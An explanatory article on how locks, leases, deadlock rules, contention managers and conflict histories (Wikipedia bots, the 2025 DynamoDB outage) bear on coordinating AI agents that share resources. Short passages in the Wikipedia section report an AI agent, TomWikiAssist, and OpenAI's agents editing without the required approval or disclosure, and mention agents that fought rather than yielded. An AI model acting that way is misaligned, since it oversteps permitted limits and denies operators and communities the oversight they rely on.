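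Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and changes servers and other infrastructure from a written description. It keeps a record, called the state, of what it manages, and locks the state during any operation that could change it. The command `force-unlock` removes a stuck lock. HashiCorp's *State Locking* restricts the command to the user's own lock, after automatic unlocking has failed, because removing someone else's could let two processes write at once. HashiCorp's *Recover state from backup overview* advises first finding out why the lock got stuck. OpenTofu is derived from Terraform, and its manual is stricter. Its *Recovering from State Disasters* requires users to be "completely certain what happened to the process".

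An agent can do some of this checking. Spacelift, which sells software for managing infrastructure, recommends reading the lock's `Who` and `Created` fields, confirming that any automated job named there has ended, and waiting a few minutes if the lock is very recent. But agents that share an account may appear under the same name, so an agent could mistake another agent's lock for its own.

The command also requires the lock's unique ID. If the stuck lock disappears while the agent is investigating and a new operation's lock replaces it, the old ID won't match and the command won't remove the new lock. The agent still has to establish that the lock it intends to remove is stale.

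Removing a lock does not repair work its holder left unfinished. According to HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command*, force-unlocking does not modify the infrastructure. If the holder crashed after creating a server but before recording it, the server still exists but is missing from Terraform's state. An agent that continues without comparing the state with the infrastructure may create a second server.

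### Claims that expire when a coding agent crashes

*dibs* (polymatx, 2026) lets coding agents working on the same project lease files or folders. An agent gives a reason for its claim and holds it for 30 minutes by default. It can renew the claim or ask for a different period, up to 24 hours. If the agent's session crashes, the claim expires and the tool logs this. Expiry also frees files when agents finish their work but fail to release their claims, as some agents in teams have done.

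The default is 180 times as long as the 10-second lease in Gray and Cheriton's example. Agents need more time because they may reason or run tests for minutes between edits. But a crash can leave files blocked for half an hour.

Suppose an agent named Alice claims a file, her claim expires during a long test run, and Bob then claims the file. If Alice runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an optional add-on checks each edit before it happens. It blocks her next edit and shows her Bob's name, his reason and the time his claim expires. This serves much the same purpose as refusing token 33, but the check runs just before the write, not as part of it. For other agents, *dibs* can check claims at commit time.

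These protections depend on the agents' cooperation. If the tool can't run, edits go ahead as usual. Claims are also visible only on one machine. The developer reports that agents "consistently adjust course" when they see why an edit was blocked, but gives no measurements. When a claim expires, the tool frees the files without checking what the crashed agent left in them, so the next agent still has to inspect them.

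### Removing an absent worker's lock from a machine

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has a detailed rule for a similar problem. Before servicing a machine, a worker puts a padlock on its power switch so that nobody can start it. The lock has to identify that worker, and 29 CFR 1910.147(e)(3) requires the same worker to remove it.

As an exception, when the worker is not available, the employer can direct somebody else to remove the lock, but only under a documented procedure for which it has provided training. The employer must also be able to show that the procedure is as safe as having the worker remove the lock. The procedure must include at least the first three steps in the table below. The next two steps come from the general rules for putting a machine back into service.

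| What the regulation requires | What would correspond to it for an agent | Could the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the worker is not at the facility | Verify that the owner is not running anywhere it could still write from | Often on one machine; on a network, only with access to every place the owner might run |
| Make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock has been removed | Message the owner and its principal | Yes, if the lock or the logs identify them |
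| Make sure the worker knows before resuming work there | Make sure the owner learns of the removal before its next write | Not by message alone |
| Inspect the machine and check that everyone is clear of it | Check the data for half-finished changes and look for other programs using it | Partly; some users may be out of sight |
| Notify affected employees before starting the machine | Notify others who use the shared state before changing it | Yes, if it knows who they are |
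| Have the employer direct the removal under a documented procedure | Get approval from someone with authority over the shared state, or follow a rule they have set | It can ask or follow the rule, but can't grant itself the authority |

Checking where the owner is is less useful for software than for people. A worker who has left the building can't be caught in the machine, but a program can write to a database from anywhere. Stopping the owner's process or withdrawing its access would be closer to confirming that a worker has left, but an agent may not have the authority to do either.

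Making sure that the owner knows is harder still. Somebody can tell a worker what happened when they arrive the next morning, but a paused program resumes at its next instruction, which may be the write itself, without first reading its messages. With fencing tokens, the storage can refuse that write even if the owner hasn't learned that it lost the lock.

Following the procedure matters more than which tool removes the lock. In a letter to a consultant, OSHA (2000) withdrew an earlier interpretation that employers had to cut such locks off and could not use a master key. The letter allows a master key if the employer follows the procedure and carefully controls who can get the key. An agent with an administrator's password always has something like a master key, so rules have to control when it may use the password.

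A worker's absence may not be enough reason to remove a lock either. *The real scoop on LOTO*, a discussion on an electricians' forum, quotes a passage in which OSHA rules out removal for "convenience or simple unavailability of the employee" and expects it only in a true emergency. Few software locks need a rule that strict, because removing one is unlikely to injure anyone. A principal could, for example, let an agent delete `index.lock` in its own working tree once it has confirmed that no Git process is running there, but require it to ask before removing a lock on shared infrastructure.

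## Two live transactions that want the same data

Even if a finder confirms that the owner is alive and working, it still has to know which of them should give way. Databases settle this with short rules that either side can apply without asking anybody.

### Deadlock

Making the second transaction wait for the first fails when each holds something the other needs. Suppose one transaction moves $7 from Bob to Joe while another moves $2 from Joe to Bob. One locks Bob's balance, the other locks Joe's, and then each requests the lock that the other holds. Neither has crashed, but they will wait for each other forever, which is called a deadlock. Deadlocks can also form longer loops, with A waiting for B, B for C and C for A, but most involve only two transactions.

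A database can let deadlocks happen and then break them. It keeps a record of which transaction is waiting for which, searches the record for loops, and aborts one transaction in each loop, which releases its locks. It tries to pick the transaction that is least disruptive to abort, based on how much work each has done and how much it has left. If the data is spread over several machines, the database has to combine their records first, because a loop may not appear in any single record.

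### Wait-die and wound-wait

Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, in *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems* (1978, reprinted in 2009), proposed two rules that prevent deadlocks without such a record. Every transaction gets a timestamp when it starts, so an older transaction has a lower number. A transaction that finds a lock compares its timestamp with the holder's. The rules work as follows for an older transaction, T5, and a younger one, T9.

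| Situation | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| T5 asks for a lock that T9 holds | T5 waits | T9 aborts and T5 takes the lock |
| T9 asks for a lock that T5 holds | T9 aborts and tries again later | T9 waits |

The names describe what the asking transaction does. Under wait-die it either waits or "dies", and under wound-wait it either "wounds" the holder or waits. The holder is "wounded" rather than "killed" because it may commit before the abort reaches it. T5 gets the lock whether T9 commits or aborts.

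In the bank example, say T5 has locked Bob's balance and T9 has locked Joe's. Under wait-die, T5 asks for Joe's balance and waits. T9 aborts when it asks for Bob's balance, which releases its lock on Joe's and lets T5 finish. Under wound-wait, T5's request for Joe's balance aborts T9 immediately, even if T9 is already waiting for Bob's.

Under wait-die, a transaction only waits for a younger one, so the timestamps rise along any chain of waiting transactions. T5 may wait for T9, and T9 for T12, but T12 can't wait for T5, so the chain can't form a loop. Under wound-wait, a transaction only waits for an older one, so the timestamps fall along the chain and it can't form a loop either.

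A transaction that restarts keeps its old timestamp, because otherwise it might never finish. Suppose T9 aborts under wait-die and comes back as T14. If T11 now holds the lock, T14 is younger and has to abort again. By the time it returns as T20, another transaction may hold the lock. If it comes back as T9 instead, it is older than T11 and may wait. Only a limited number of transactions can be older than T9, and once they have finished, neither rule can abort it.

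The rules differ in when the younger transaction loses its work. Wound-wait can abort T9 even when it has all its locks and has almost finished. Wait-die aborts a transaction only when it requests a lock, so a transaction that has all its locks is safe. Before that point, it may abort several times over the same lock.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, offers both rules to programs such as graphics drivers that lock many blocks of memory at once. Its documentation, *Wound/Wait Deadlock-Proof Mutex Design*, recommends wound-wait when few transactions compete at a time and the programmer wants fewer aborts. A developer's notes on an update to the kernel's code and documentation describe a test on a four-core machine in which each thread locked 800 randomly chosen items out of 100,000, released them, and repeated this 100,000 times.

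| Threads | Wound-wait | Wait-die |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 100 aborts, 17 seconds | about 150,000 aborts, 19 seconds |
| 16 | about 360,000 aborts, 109 seconds | about 450,000 aborts, 82 seconds |

With four threads, wait-die caused about 1,500 times as many aborts as wound-wait but took only two seconds longer, so each abort added very little time here. With 16 threads, wound-wait still caused fewer aborts but was slower. The developer suggests this may be because sleeping transactions held more locks.

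### Contention managers

Software transactional memory uses transactions to let threads share data in a program's own memory without locks. In the design described in *Software Transactional Memory for Dynamic-sized Data Structures* (Herlihy, Luchangco, Moir and colleagues, 2003), a transaction changes a private copy of each object. Each transaction has a status of active, committed or aborted. It commits by changing its status from active to committed with one compare-and-swap, which makes all its copies the current versions at once.

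One transaction can abort another by changing the other's status from active to aborted. Only one change to that status can succeed, whether it commits the transaction or aborts it, as with Percolator's primary lock. A transaction can therefore always try to abort one it conflicts with, so it needs a policy on when to do so. The contention manager is the part of the program that decides whether the transaction waits, aborts itself or aborts the other.

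Scherer and Scott (2005) explain in *Advanced Contention Management for Dynamic Software Transactional Memory* that transactions can deadlock if they never abort each other and livelock if they always do. In a livelock, both transactions keep running, but each aborts the other before it can finish.

A manager called Polite waits for a random time and tries again, and the average wait doubles with each conflict over the same object. After a maximum number of rounds, it aborts the conflicting transaction. Scherer and Scott found that 22 rounds worked well on their machine, with an average total wait of well under a second.

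Karma is designed to protect transactions that have done a lot of work. It measures work roughly, by counting the objects a transaction has opened, and it keeps the count if the transaction aborts. A transaction may abort another only when it has tried to open the object they both want more times than the difference between their counts. For example, a transaction that has opened 3 objects can't abort one that has opened 10 until its eighth attempt. This lets a short transaction eventually get past a long one. But Guerraoui, Herlihy and Pochon point out in *Toward a Theory of Transactional Contention Managers* (2005) that a transaction could in theory starve under Karma, because newcomers may keep building up higher counts and aborting it.

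Their own manager, Greedy, rules this out. Each transaction gets a timestamp when it first starts, keeps it through every restart, and has priority over all transactions with later timestamps. When transaction A is about to make an access that conflicts with transaction B, two rules apply:

1. If B has lower priority than A, or B is waiting for another transaction, A aborts B.
2. If B has higher priority than A and is not waiting, A waits until B commits, aborts or starts waiting. If B starts waiting, rule 1 applies.

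This resembles wound-wait, except that even a younger transaction can abort one that is waiting. The oldest running transaction never waits and no other transaction can abort it, so at any moment at least one running transaction will finish without interruption. Every transaction eventually becomes the oldest, so each one commits within a bounded time, provided none stalls forever.

Guerraoui and colleagues compare Greedy with the best possible schedule when the objects each transaction will need are known in advance. If all the transactions start together and share s objects, Greedy takes at most s(s+1)+2 times as long to finish them, or at most 112 times as long for 10 objects.

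*Transactional Contention Management as a Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling Problem* (Attiya, Epstein and colleagues, 2006) improved the bound to one proportional to s. The proof allows transactions to start at any time and have any length, but it assumes that writing takes at least a fixed share α of the total running time. Two transactions can't write to the same object at once, so the ideal schedule can have at most s of them writing at a time. If the transactions would take D hours one after another, the ideal schedule needs at least αD/s hours. Greedy needs at most D hours, because at least one running transaction is always on its way to finishing. Both figures leave out periods when there is nothing to run. Greedy therefore takes at most s/α times as long as the ideal schedule, which is 20 times as long for 10 objects if writing takes half the running time.

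Attiya and colleagues also prove that the worst case must grow in proportion to s for any deterministic manager that never holds back a transaction it could run without a conflict. Such a manager has no information about what a transaction will request next, and in the worst cases the conflicts appear only near the end.

### The Hawk-Dove game

Greedy works because the software carries out every abort. Animals that compete for a territory have nothing to enforce a rule, yet the intruder often leaves without a fight. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to study such contests, as Maynard Smith (1989) recalls in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*

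In the basic game, a hawk fights for the prize and a dove retreats from anyone who fights. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) describes the standard payoffs. Two doves share the prize equally, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each has an equal chance of winning. If the prize is worth V = 4 and losing a fight lowers a hawk's payoff by C = 12, each hawk gets (4 − 12)/2 = −4 on average.

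A third strategy, called bourgeois, is to fight as the owner and yield as the intruder. Suppose each player is the owner in half of its contests.

- Bourgeois against bourgeois gets 4 as the owner and 0 as the intruder, an average of 2.
- Dove against bourgeois gets 0 when the other player is the owner and fights. It gets 2 when the other player is the intruder, because both then act as doves and share. The average is 1.
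- Hawk against bourgeois gets −4 when the other player is the owner and 4 when the other player is the intruder, an average of 0.

If everyone else is bourgeois, a player that switches to hawk or dove does worse, so the strategy is stable without enforcement. In general, bourgeois against bourgeois gets V/2, while hawk against bourgeois gets half of (V − C)/2 plus half of V, or (3V − C)/4. V/2 is larger exactly when C is greater than V. If V were 4 and C only 2, a hawk among bourgeois players would average 2.5 while they averaged 2, so a player would do better by ignoring ownership. A dove among bourgeois players gets V/4, which is always less than V/2.

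In this model, ownership is just a difference that both sides can see. It doesn't make the owner stronger or the territory more valuable to it. The opposite convention, in which owners yield to intruders, is stable under the same condition, but it would work poorly for shared files because whoever took over a file would have to give it up to the next arrival.

The bourgeois rule also can't replace timestamps when transactions compete for more than one item. In the bank example, T5 got to Bob's balance first and T9 got to Joe's first. If each keeps the balance it has and waits for the other, they deadlock. Wait-die and wound-wait avoid this by comparing the transactions' ages, so the same transaction has priority for both balances. Under wound-wait, T5 takes Joe's balance from T9, even though T9 got to it first.

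### Where the assumptions fail for AI agents

Every rule based on order of arrival requires both sides to agree on who came first. In a database, timestamps can come from one shared counter. If several machines issue them, each adds its own ID number to break ties. Agents often have no equivalent. Arrival could mean when the principal gave the instruction, when the session started or when the agent first edited the file, and another agent may be able to see only the last of these.

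The convention works less well when players make mistakes about who was first. Suppose that owners always recognise their own territory, but intruders wrongly think they were first in a fraction p of contests. Two bourgeois players then fight in those contests, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 2 − 6p. A dove, which always yields, averages 1 − p against bourgeois players, so it does better than they do if intruders are wrong more than a fifth of the time. The threshold depends on the values chosen for V and C, but an agent that can't reliably tell who was first has a similar reason to defer.

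Both sides also have to follow the rule. With V = 4 and C = 12, a bourgeois player that meets a hawk averages −2, because it gets nothing as the intruder and has to fight as the owner. A database transaction can't refuse to abort, but an agent may never learn that it should, or may carry on anyway. In one experiment, agents with contradictory orders fought instead of yielding. Wound-wait is especially demanding because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, it requires a reliable way to interrupt the running transaction. In Linux, a wounded transaction checks whether it should back off when it next needs a lock that another transaction holds. An agent could make a similar check before each tool call, but somebody would have to build that into its tools.

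The assumption that restarting loses little work fails most clearly. Suppose one agent starts at 9:00 and another at 9:10, and by noon the 9:10 agent needs only five more minutes with a file. If the 9:00 agent asks for that file, wound-wait aborts the 9:10 agent, losing almost three hours of work to avoid a five-minute wait. Wait-die would have the 9:00 agent wait. But if the 9:10 agent asks for a file that the 9:00 agent holds, wait-die aborts the 9:10 agent, with the same loss.

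Greedy can waste even more. Guerraoui and colleagues describe a bad case that can be illustrated with three objects and four one-hour transactions, T1 to T4. T1 is the oldest.

| Transaction | Opens at the start | Opens just before the end |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | nothing | X |
| T2 | X | Y |
| T3 | Y | Z |
| T4 | Z | nothing |

Just before the hour is up, T3 asks for Z and aborts T4. T2 then asks for Y and aborts T3, and T1 asks for X and aborts T2. Only T1 commits. The other three start again, and one transaction commits each hour, so all four take four hours to finish. An ideal schedule would run T1 and T3 together and then T2 and T4, which takes two hours. Greedy also discards three nearly complete runs in the first hour, two in the second and one in the third, or almost six hours of work. That hardly matters if a transaction takes a millisecond, but it matters if the transactions are four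 agents' hour-long tasks, as they could be. An agent also may not be able to restart cleanly, because it may have already sent an email it can't take back.

Letting agents wait and breaking deadlocks only when they occur would probably waste less work. A few agents on one project could keep a shared record of who is waiting for whom, and when a loop appears, the agent that would lose the least work could give way. But an agent might hold a file for hours while others wait. It could shorten the wait by releasing files it has finished with, though it would then have to check whether they had changed before relying on them again.

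None of these rules depends on whose work is more valuable or who has authority to make the change. Timestamps would put a spelling correction that began at 9:00 ahead of an urgent security repair that began at 9:10. Karma protects work already done, even if nobody needs it. Scherer and Scott describe versions that account for importance, in which a thread with priority 3 should get through 50% more work than one with priority 2. But somebody has to assign those priorities beforehand, as with a protocol that ranks AI agents in advance. A finder that has no ranking can't work one out from timestamps, and may have to escalate.

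The rules also assume that both transactions should eventually take effect. That is right for the two bank transfers, since Bob and Joe want both payments to go through and the order doesn't affect the final balances. But if one agent's task is to turn a setting on and the other's is to turn it off, wait-die, wound-wait and Greedy would all let one agent finish and then let the other reverse its work.

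## Wikipedia bots that reverted each other's edits

Wikipedia has years of public records of programs reversing each other's work. Its bots are scripts that make repetitive edits, such as fixing links, checking spelling and undoing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) puts bots' share of edits across all language editions at about 15% in 2014. These bots follow fixed rules, and the research on them predates today's AI agents, but it is still useful because the records often show why a bot made an edit as well as what it changed.

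A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. Wikipedia keeps every saved version, so researchers can find reverts automatically by computing a short code, called a hash, from each version's full text. If versions 5 and 7 have the same hash, whoever saved version 7 reverted whoever saved version 6. This works in any language and on millions of pages, but researchers can't tell from the hashes why someone reverted an edit.

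### Counting reverts as disagreements

Tsvetkova and colleagues applied this method to 13 language editions, from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 until 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. They identified 1,549 bots and counted how often bots reverted each other and how often people reverted each other. The table gives their results for four editions.

| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | As a share of bots' edits | Reverts of other people, per person | As a share of people's edits |
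|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 0.2% | 3.1 | 7.9% |
| German | 24 | 0.4% | 2.2 | 6.9% |
| Portuguese | 185 | 0.6% | 2.3 | 6.6% |
| Arabic | 162 | 1.1% | 2.2 | 4.4% |

The number of reverts per bot is high mainly because bots make so many edits. Bots reverted each other in a much smaller share of their edits than people did.

The evidence for lasting conflict came more from the pattern of the reverts. In the English edition, 46% of bot pairs had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", which wastes resources and can lead to an impasse. They thought this was probably because people create bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.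 Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, told the Oxford Internet Institute that the antagonism was surprising because the bots were all working towards the same goal.

The study also found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia began to store those links centrally in 2013, and the researchers believed that this change had ended the conflict.

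### Sorting the reverts by purpose

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the count and then investigated what the bots had been doing. Both researchers had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, and Halfaker still did. That gave them some interest in the outcome, but they published their code, data and samples of the edits for others to check.

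A dataset covering 2001 to 2016 contains 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in the articles of seven Wikipedia language editions. Half of these reverts undid an edit that was more than 62 days old. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page.

The 46% in the earlier study is consistent with this because it covers each pair's reverts across all articles. If bot A corrects bot B's link in an article about Estonia, and bot B corrects bot A's link in an article about Niels Bohr, the pair has reverts in both directions, even though neither bot has undone the other's correction.

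To sort the reverts, Geiger and Halfaker first investigated individual cases by reading the edits, the discussions around them and the requests for permission to run the bots. They then searched the edit summaries, the short notes that accompany edits, for wording that identified each kind of work. When a pattern seemed reliable, they used it to label all the matching reverts and checked a random sample by hand. They repeated this with the unlabelled reverts, producing over 60 patterns in total.

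Two kinds of upkeep, fixing redirects and maintaining links between languages, made up 95.8% of the reverts. At most 4% could have been conflict, counting every revert that the researchers had identified as part of a fight, that had "revert" in its summary, or that they couldn't classify. Their narrower estimate was 3,007 reverts, about 0.5% of all reverts. It included only those in this group that came within 180 days and were part of a repeated exchange between the same two bots on the same page.

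The narrower estimate leaves out disputes in which one bot reverted another only once. Edit summaries can also be wrong, because a bot writes the summary its developer programmed even when it malfunctions. But these problems are unlikely to change the main result, since the upper limit is only 4%.

### Routine upkeep that looks like a fight

In interviews about the first study, its researchers gave the bots Xqbot and DarknessBot as an example of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker traced what happened. People have disagreed about whether the title of Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States should have a hyphen, a dash, or a dash with spaces around it. When somebody renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new title. After a second renaming, the oldest title leads to another redirect. Many bots fix these double redirects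 by pointing the oldest title straight at the article.

| Date | Event | The article's title has | The hyphen page points to the title with |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | An editor renames the article | a dash | a dash |
| 15 February 2009 | A second editor renames it | a dash with spaces | a dash (now only a redirect) |
| Less than five hours later | Xqbot fixes the double redirect | a dash with spaces | a dash with spaces |
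| 15 September 2009 | A third editor renames it | a dash | a dash with spaces (now only a redirect) |
| After that | DarknessBot fixes the double redirect | a dash | a dash |

DarknessBot's edit put the hyphen page back exactly as it was before Xqbot changed it, so it counts as a revert. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and each edit was correct when the bot made it. Only the people who chose the titles could have disagreed, and they may only have been following a style guide that changed.

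Links between language editions produced many more of these reverts. Before 2013, each article contained its own list of links to the same article in other languages. When somebody renamed an English article, bots had to update the links in all the other editions. If somebody then restored the old name, the bots had to change the links back, which could cause a revert in every edition where such a bot was running.

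Wikidata, a central database, made these lists redundant. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed them, reverting 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia in 20 days. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had obtained approval for the job and published a page about when and where the bot would run. Counting every revert as a conflict would wrongly make this approved cleanup the most aggressive bot conflict on record.

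### Real conflicts between bots

Mathbot and FrescoBot did work against each other. Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day. A Wikipedia link can contain both the name of a page and the words to display. Mathbot always included both, so its link to the philosopher Xenocrates had his name twice. FrescoBot removed such duplicates. Every month or two it removed the ones in Mathbot's lists, and Mathbot restored them at its next update.

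The two bots kept this up from April 2010 to October 2012, making 41 reverts in total. Their developers had no fundamental disagreement, and readers would have seen the same link either way. Neither bot could detect that it was repeating itself, and more than two years passed before a person noticed. A developer fixed the problem after someone raised it on a discussion page.

A bug started a faster conflict in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links no longer worked, but it sometimes deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. CyberBot II's edit summary described its deletions as "Rescuing 1 sources".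 After several editors reported the problem, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

Out-of-date instructions can have the same effect. In 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator told a bot called Cydebot to move the articles, but forgot to remove an older instruction that sent articles the other way. RussBot followed the older instruction and moved them all back, and Cydebot then moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed, removed the instruction and told Cydebot's developer what had happened.

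### Approval, operators and limits on reverts

Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs. The operator describes exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done. A committee called the Bot Approvals Group usually allows a short trial before it decides, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. The process gives people a chance to spot a clash in advance, but it can't catch every bug, and AnomieBOT and CyberBot II both had approval.

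Each bot also needs its own account, and the account's page has to identify its operator, who is responsible for answering questions and repairing any damage. Anyone who finds a minor problem should contact the operator. If the problem is serious, they should first try the bot's stop button, which many bots have, and then discuss it with the operator. An administrator can block a bot without a stop button.

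The policy discourages reverting trivial changes. Reverting an edit that doesn't affect what readers see creates another edit of the same kind. If the change would have been acceptable as part of a larger edit, the policy advises leaving it alone and reporting the issue to the operator.

People can also mark a page as "in use" while they make a major edit. Bots that tidy up after editors may leave marked pages alone, but those that do can ignore the marker once two hours have passed since the last edit. Each edit renews the marker like a lease, so someone who writes for three hours before saving may find that a bot has changed the page.

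A separate rule, described on Wikipedia's page on edit warring, bars anyone from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, with exceptions for cases such as obvious vandalism. The limit applies per person, so switching between accounts doesn't avoid it. An editor who repeatedly restores content is at fault even if they were right about it.

This limit works better against fast conflicts than slow ones. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II each made about five reverts a day on their worst page, which is over the limit, while Mathbot and FrescoBot made fewer than two a month between them. People also have to notice violations, because Wikipedia doesn't detect them automatically.

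If the operators themselves disagree, more people have to get involved. Mathbot also linked to redirects and to pages that list several meanings of a term, which Wikipedia's guidelines discourage. Other bots kept replacing those links. Mathbot's developer considered them useful and asked for an exception, and dozens of editors joined the argument. After two months and 17,500 words, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in its main lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every real conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found.

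### What a finder can learn from a reversal

An agent that finds its own change undone should probably look for an ordinary explanation before suspecting that another agent is working against it. Agents with contradictory orders did suspect this in one experiment, but on Wikipedia even repeated reversals between bots were usually harmless. About 30,600 of the bots' reverts came within 180 days and were part of a repeated exchange between the same two bots on the same page. Geiger and Halfaker classed nine in ten of these as routine.

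That proportion won't hold in other settings, since most of those reverts involved redirects or links between languages. A team of coding agents might have far fewer routine reversals. But the agents would still need to know why a change was undone before they could call it a conflict.

Something that changed after the finder's own edit may explain the conflict. If Xqbot had been an AI agent, it could have looked at the article's history, seen the new title and left DarknessBot's edit alone, since restoring its own version would have created another double redirect. A finder should also compare the log message with the change itself, because the two can differ, as when CyberBot II's summaries described the opposite of what it was doing.

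If an agent still can't explain why another agent reversed its work, it can ask that agent's operator, or have its principal ask. AnomieBOT kept repairing the same references, and the damage stopped only when people contacted CyberBot II's developer. An agent in AnomieBOT's position could have contacted the developer after the second or third deletion.

This depends on knowing who the operator is, which can be difficult with AI agents. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors discovered that the account TomWikiAssist was an AI agent. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent admitted it had not applied for approval, and that an administrator blocked it. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent later named its supposed operator, but editors had no simple way to verify the name. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation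 announced in October that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and approval its rules require. An editor who found one of those edits would have had no operator named on the account to contact.

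## Clean-up that destroyed live systems: AWS and DataTalks.Club

Anyone can use a Wikipedia page's history to restore what a bot wrongly removed, but servers and databases have no such history unless someone has set up backups. When an agent deletes something it has found, it usually does so because the thing looks like a leftover, such as an old version that nobody uses or a by-product of the agent's own earlier work. In two incidents, in October 2025 and February 2026, automated systems deleted apparent leftovers that were live.

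### How DynamoDB updates its addresses

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Programs connect to it by name, and DNS, the internet's directory, translates that name into a machine's numerical address. In each region, hundreds of load balancers (systems that spread requests over many servers) share the traffic, so Amazon's software constantly adjusts which of their addresses DNS gives out and how often.

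AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that do this. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists which load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each. A DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate locations and apply the same plans, so updates continue if one of them fails.

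In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the design in more detail. Each plan has its own set of records in Route 53, and the public name points to the plan in use. To switch plans, an Enactor creates the new plan's records and then changes the pointer. Old plans stay for a while, so an operator can return to one by changing the pointer. Amazon was worried about running out of records, so an Enactor that has finished applying a plan deletes much older plans.

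The Enactors take turns by using a lock, a DNS record that contains the holder's name and an expiry time. Each batch of changes starts by deleting the lock record exactly as the Enactor last read it and writing a new one. If another Enactor has taken the lock, the record no longer matches, and the whole batch fails because Route 53 applies either all of a batch or none of it.

This is an atomic check, like Percolator's, but it only confirms who holds the lock. An Enactor checked only once whether its plan was newer than the one in place, before it started updating DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that programs connect to. Each endpoint had a separate lock, so a long time could pass between that check and the last change.

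### How the clean-up deleted a plan in use

On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row. It waited between attempts, so it fell far behind the others. The table shows what followed, using plan numbers that Howard made up for the talk. Enactor A is the delayed one, and B is one of the others.

| Step | What happened | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|
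| 1 | A checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in place and starts applying it | An earlier plan |
| 2 | A keeps failing to get a lock while the Planner writes newer plans | Newer plans, applied by the other Enactors |
| 3 | B finishes applying plan 145 to every endpoint and starts its clean-up | 145 |
| 4 | A gets the lock and applies plan 110 | 110 |
| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is much older than plan 145 | None |

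A's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 4. The engineers had considered that an Enactor might briefly restore an older plan. They accepted that risk because the Enactors were constantly installing new plans, so a newer one would soon replace it. They hadn't expected an Enactor to restore a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

Howard described the Enactors' updates as idempotent, so applying plan 145 twice is harmless. But idempotence doesn't protect against applying plan 110 after plan 145, which isn't a repeat and replaces newer information with older information.

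B's clean-up used a plan's age to decide whether the plan was still needed. This was normally reliable, since the Enactors kept moving to newer plans. Plan 110 was old, but the main endpoint had just started using it again.

### Why the automation could not repair the damage

The next plan should soon have fixed the problem. However, each switch to a new plan also updated a second pointer, the rollback record, which let operators return to the previous plan. Both changes were in the same batch. With no active plan, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the code could not handle this. The batch failed, so no Enactor could install another plan.

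DNS still answered requests for DynamoDB's address without an error, but the answers were empty. From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB through its main endpoint in Northern Virginia. Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 AM. They had received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools also depended on the Enactors. Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM, and customers could connect again by 2:40 AM, as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

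Other services took longer to recover, including EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, because an expired lease only prevented EC2 from starting new ones on that physical server. When DynamoDB came back, so many physical servers needed leases that attempts timed out before the system could finish them. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, which had all its leases back by 5:28 AM.

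Another automated process then took working load balancers out of service. EC2's network settings were slow to reach newly started servers, which caused some load balancers to fail health checks. The health-checking system removed them and put them back when they passed the next check. According to AWS, the whole event ended at 2:20 PM, more than 14 hours after it began, although it took until 4:05 the next morning to restore some data warehouses.

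Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide because the same failure could have happened in any region. DynamoDB could keep running without new plans, though operators couldn't easily add capacity. By 28 October, Amazon had installed a fix everywhere and switched the automation back on. It also announced extra protections against applying wrong plans, and a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This limit reduces the harm from a mistaken removal, but it can delay the removal of equipment that has failed. The limit would not have protected plan 110, because deleting that one plan was enough to cause the outage.

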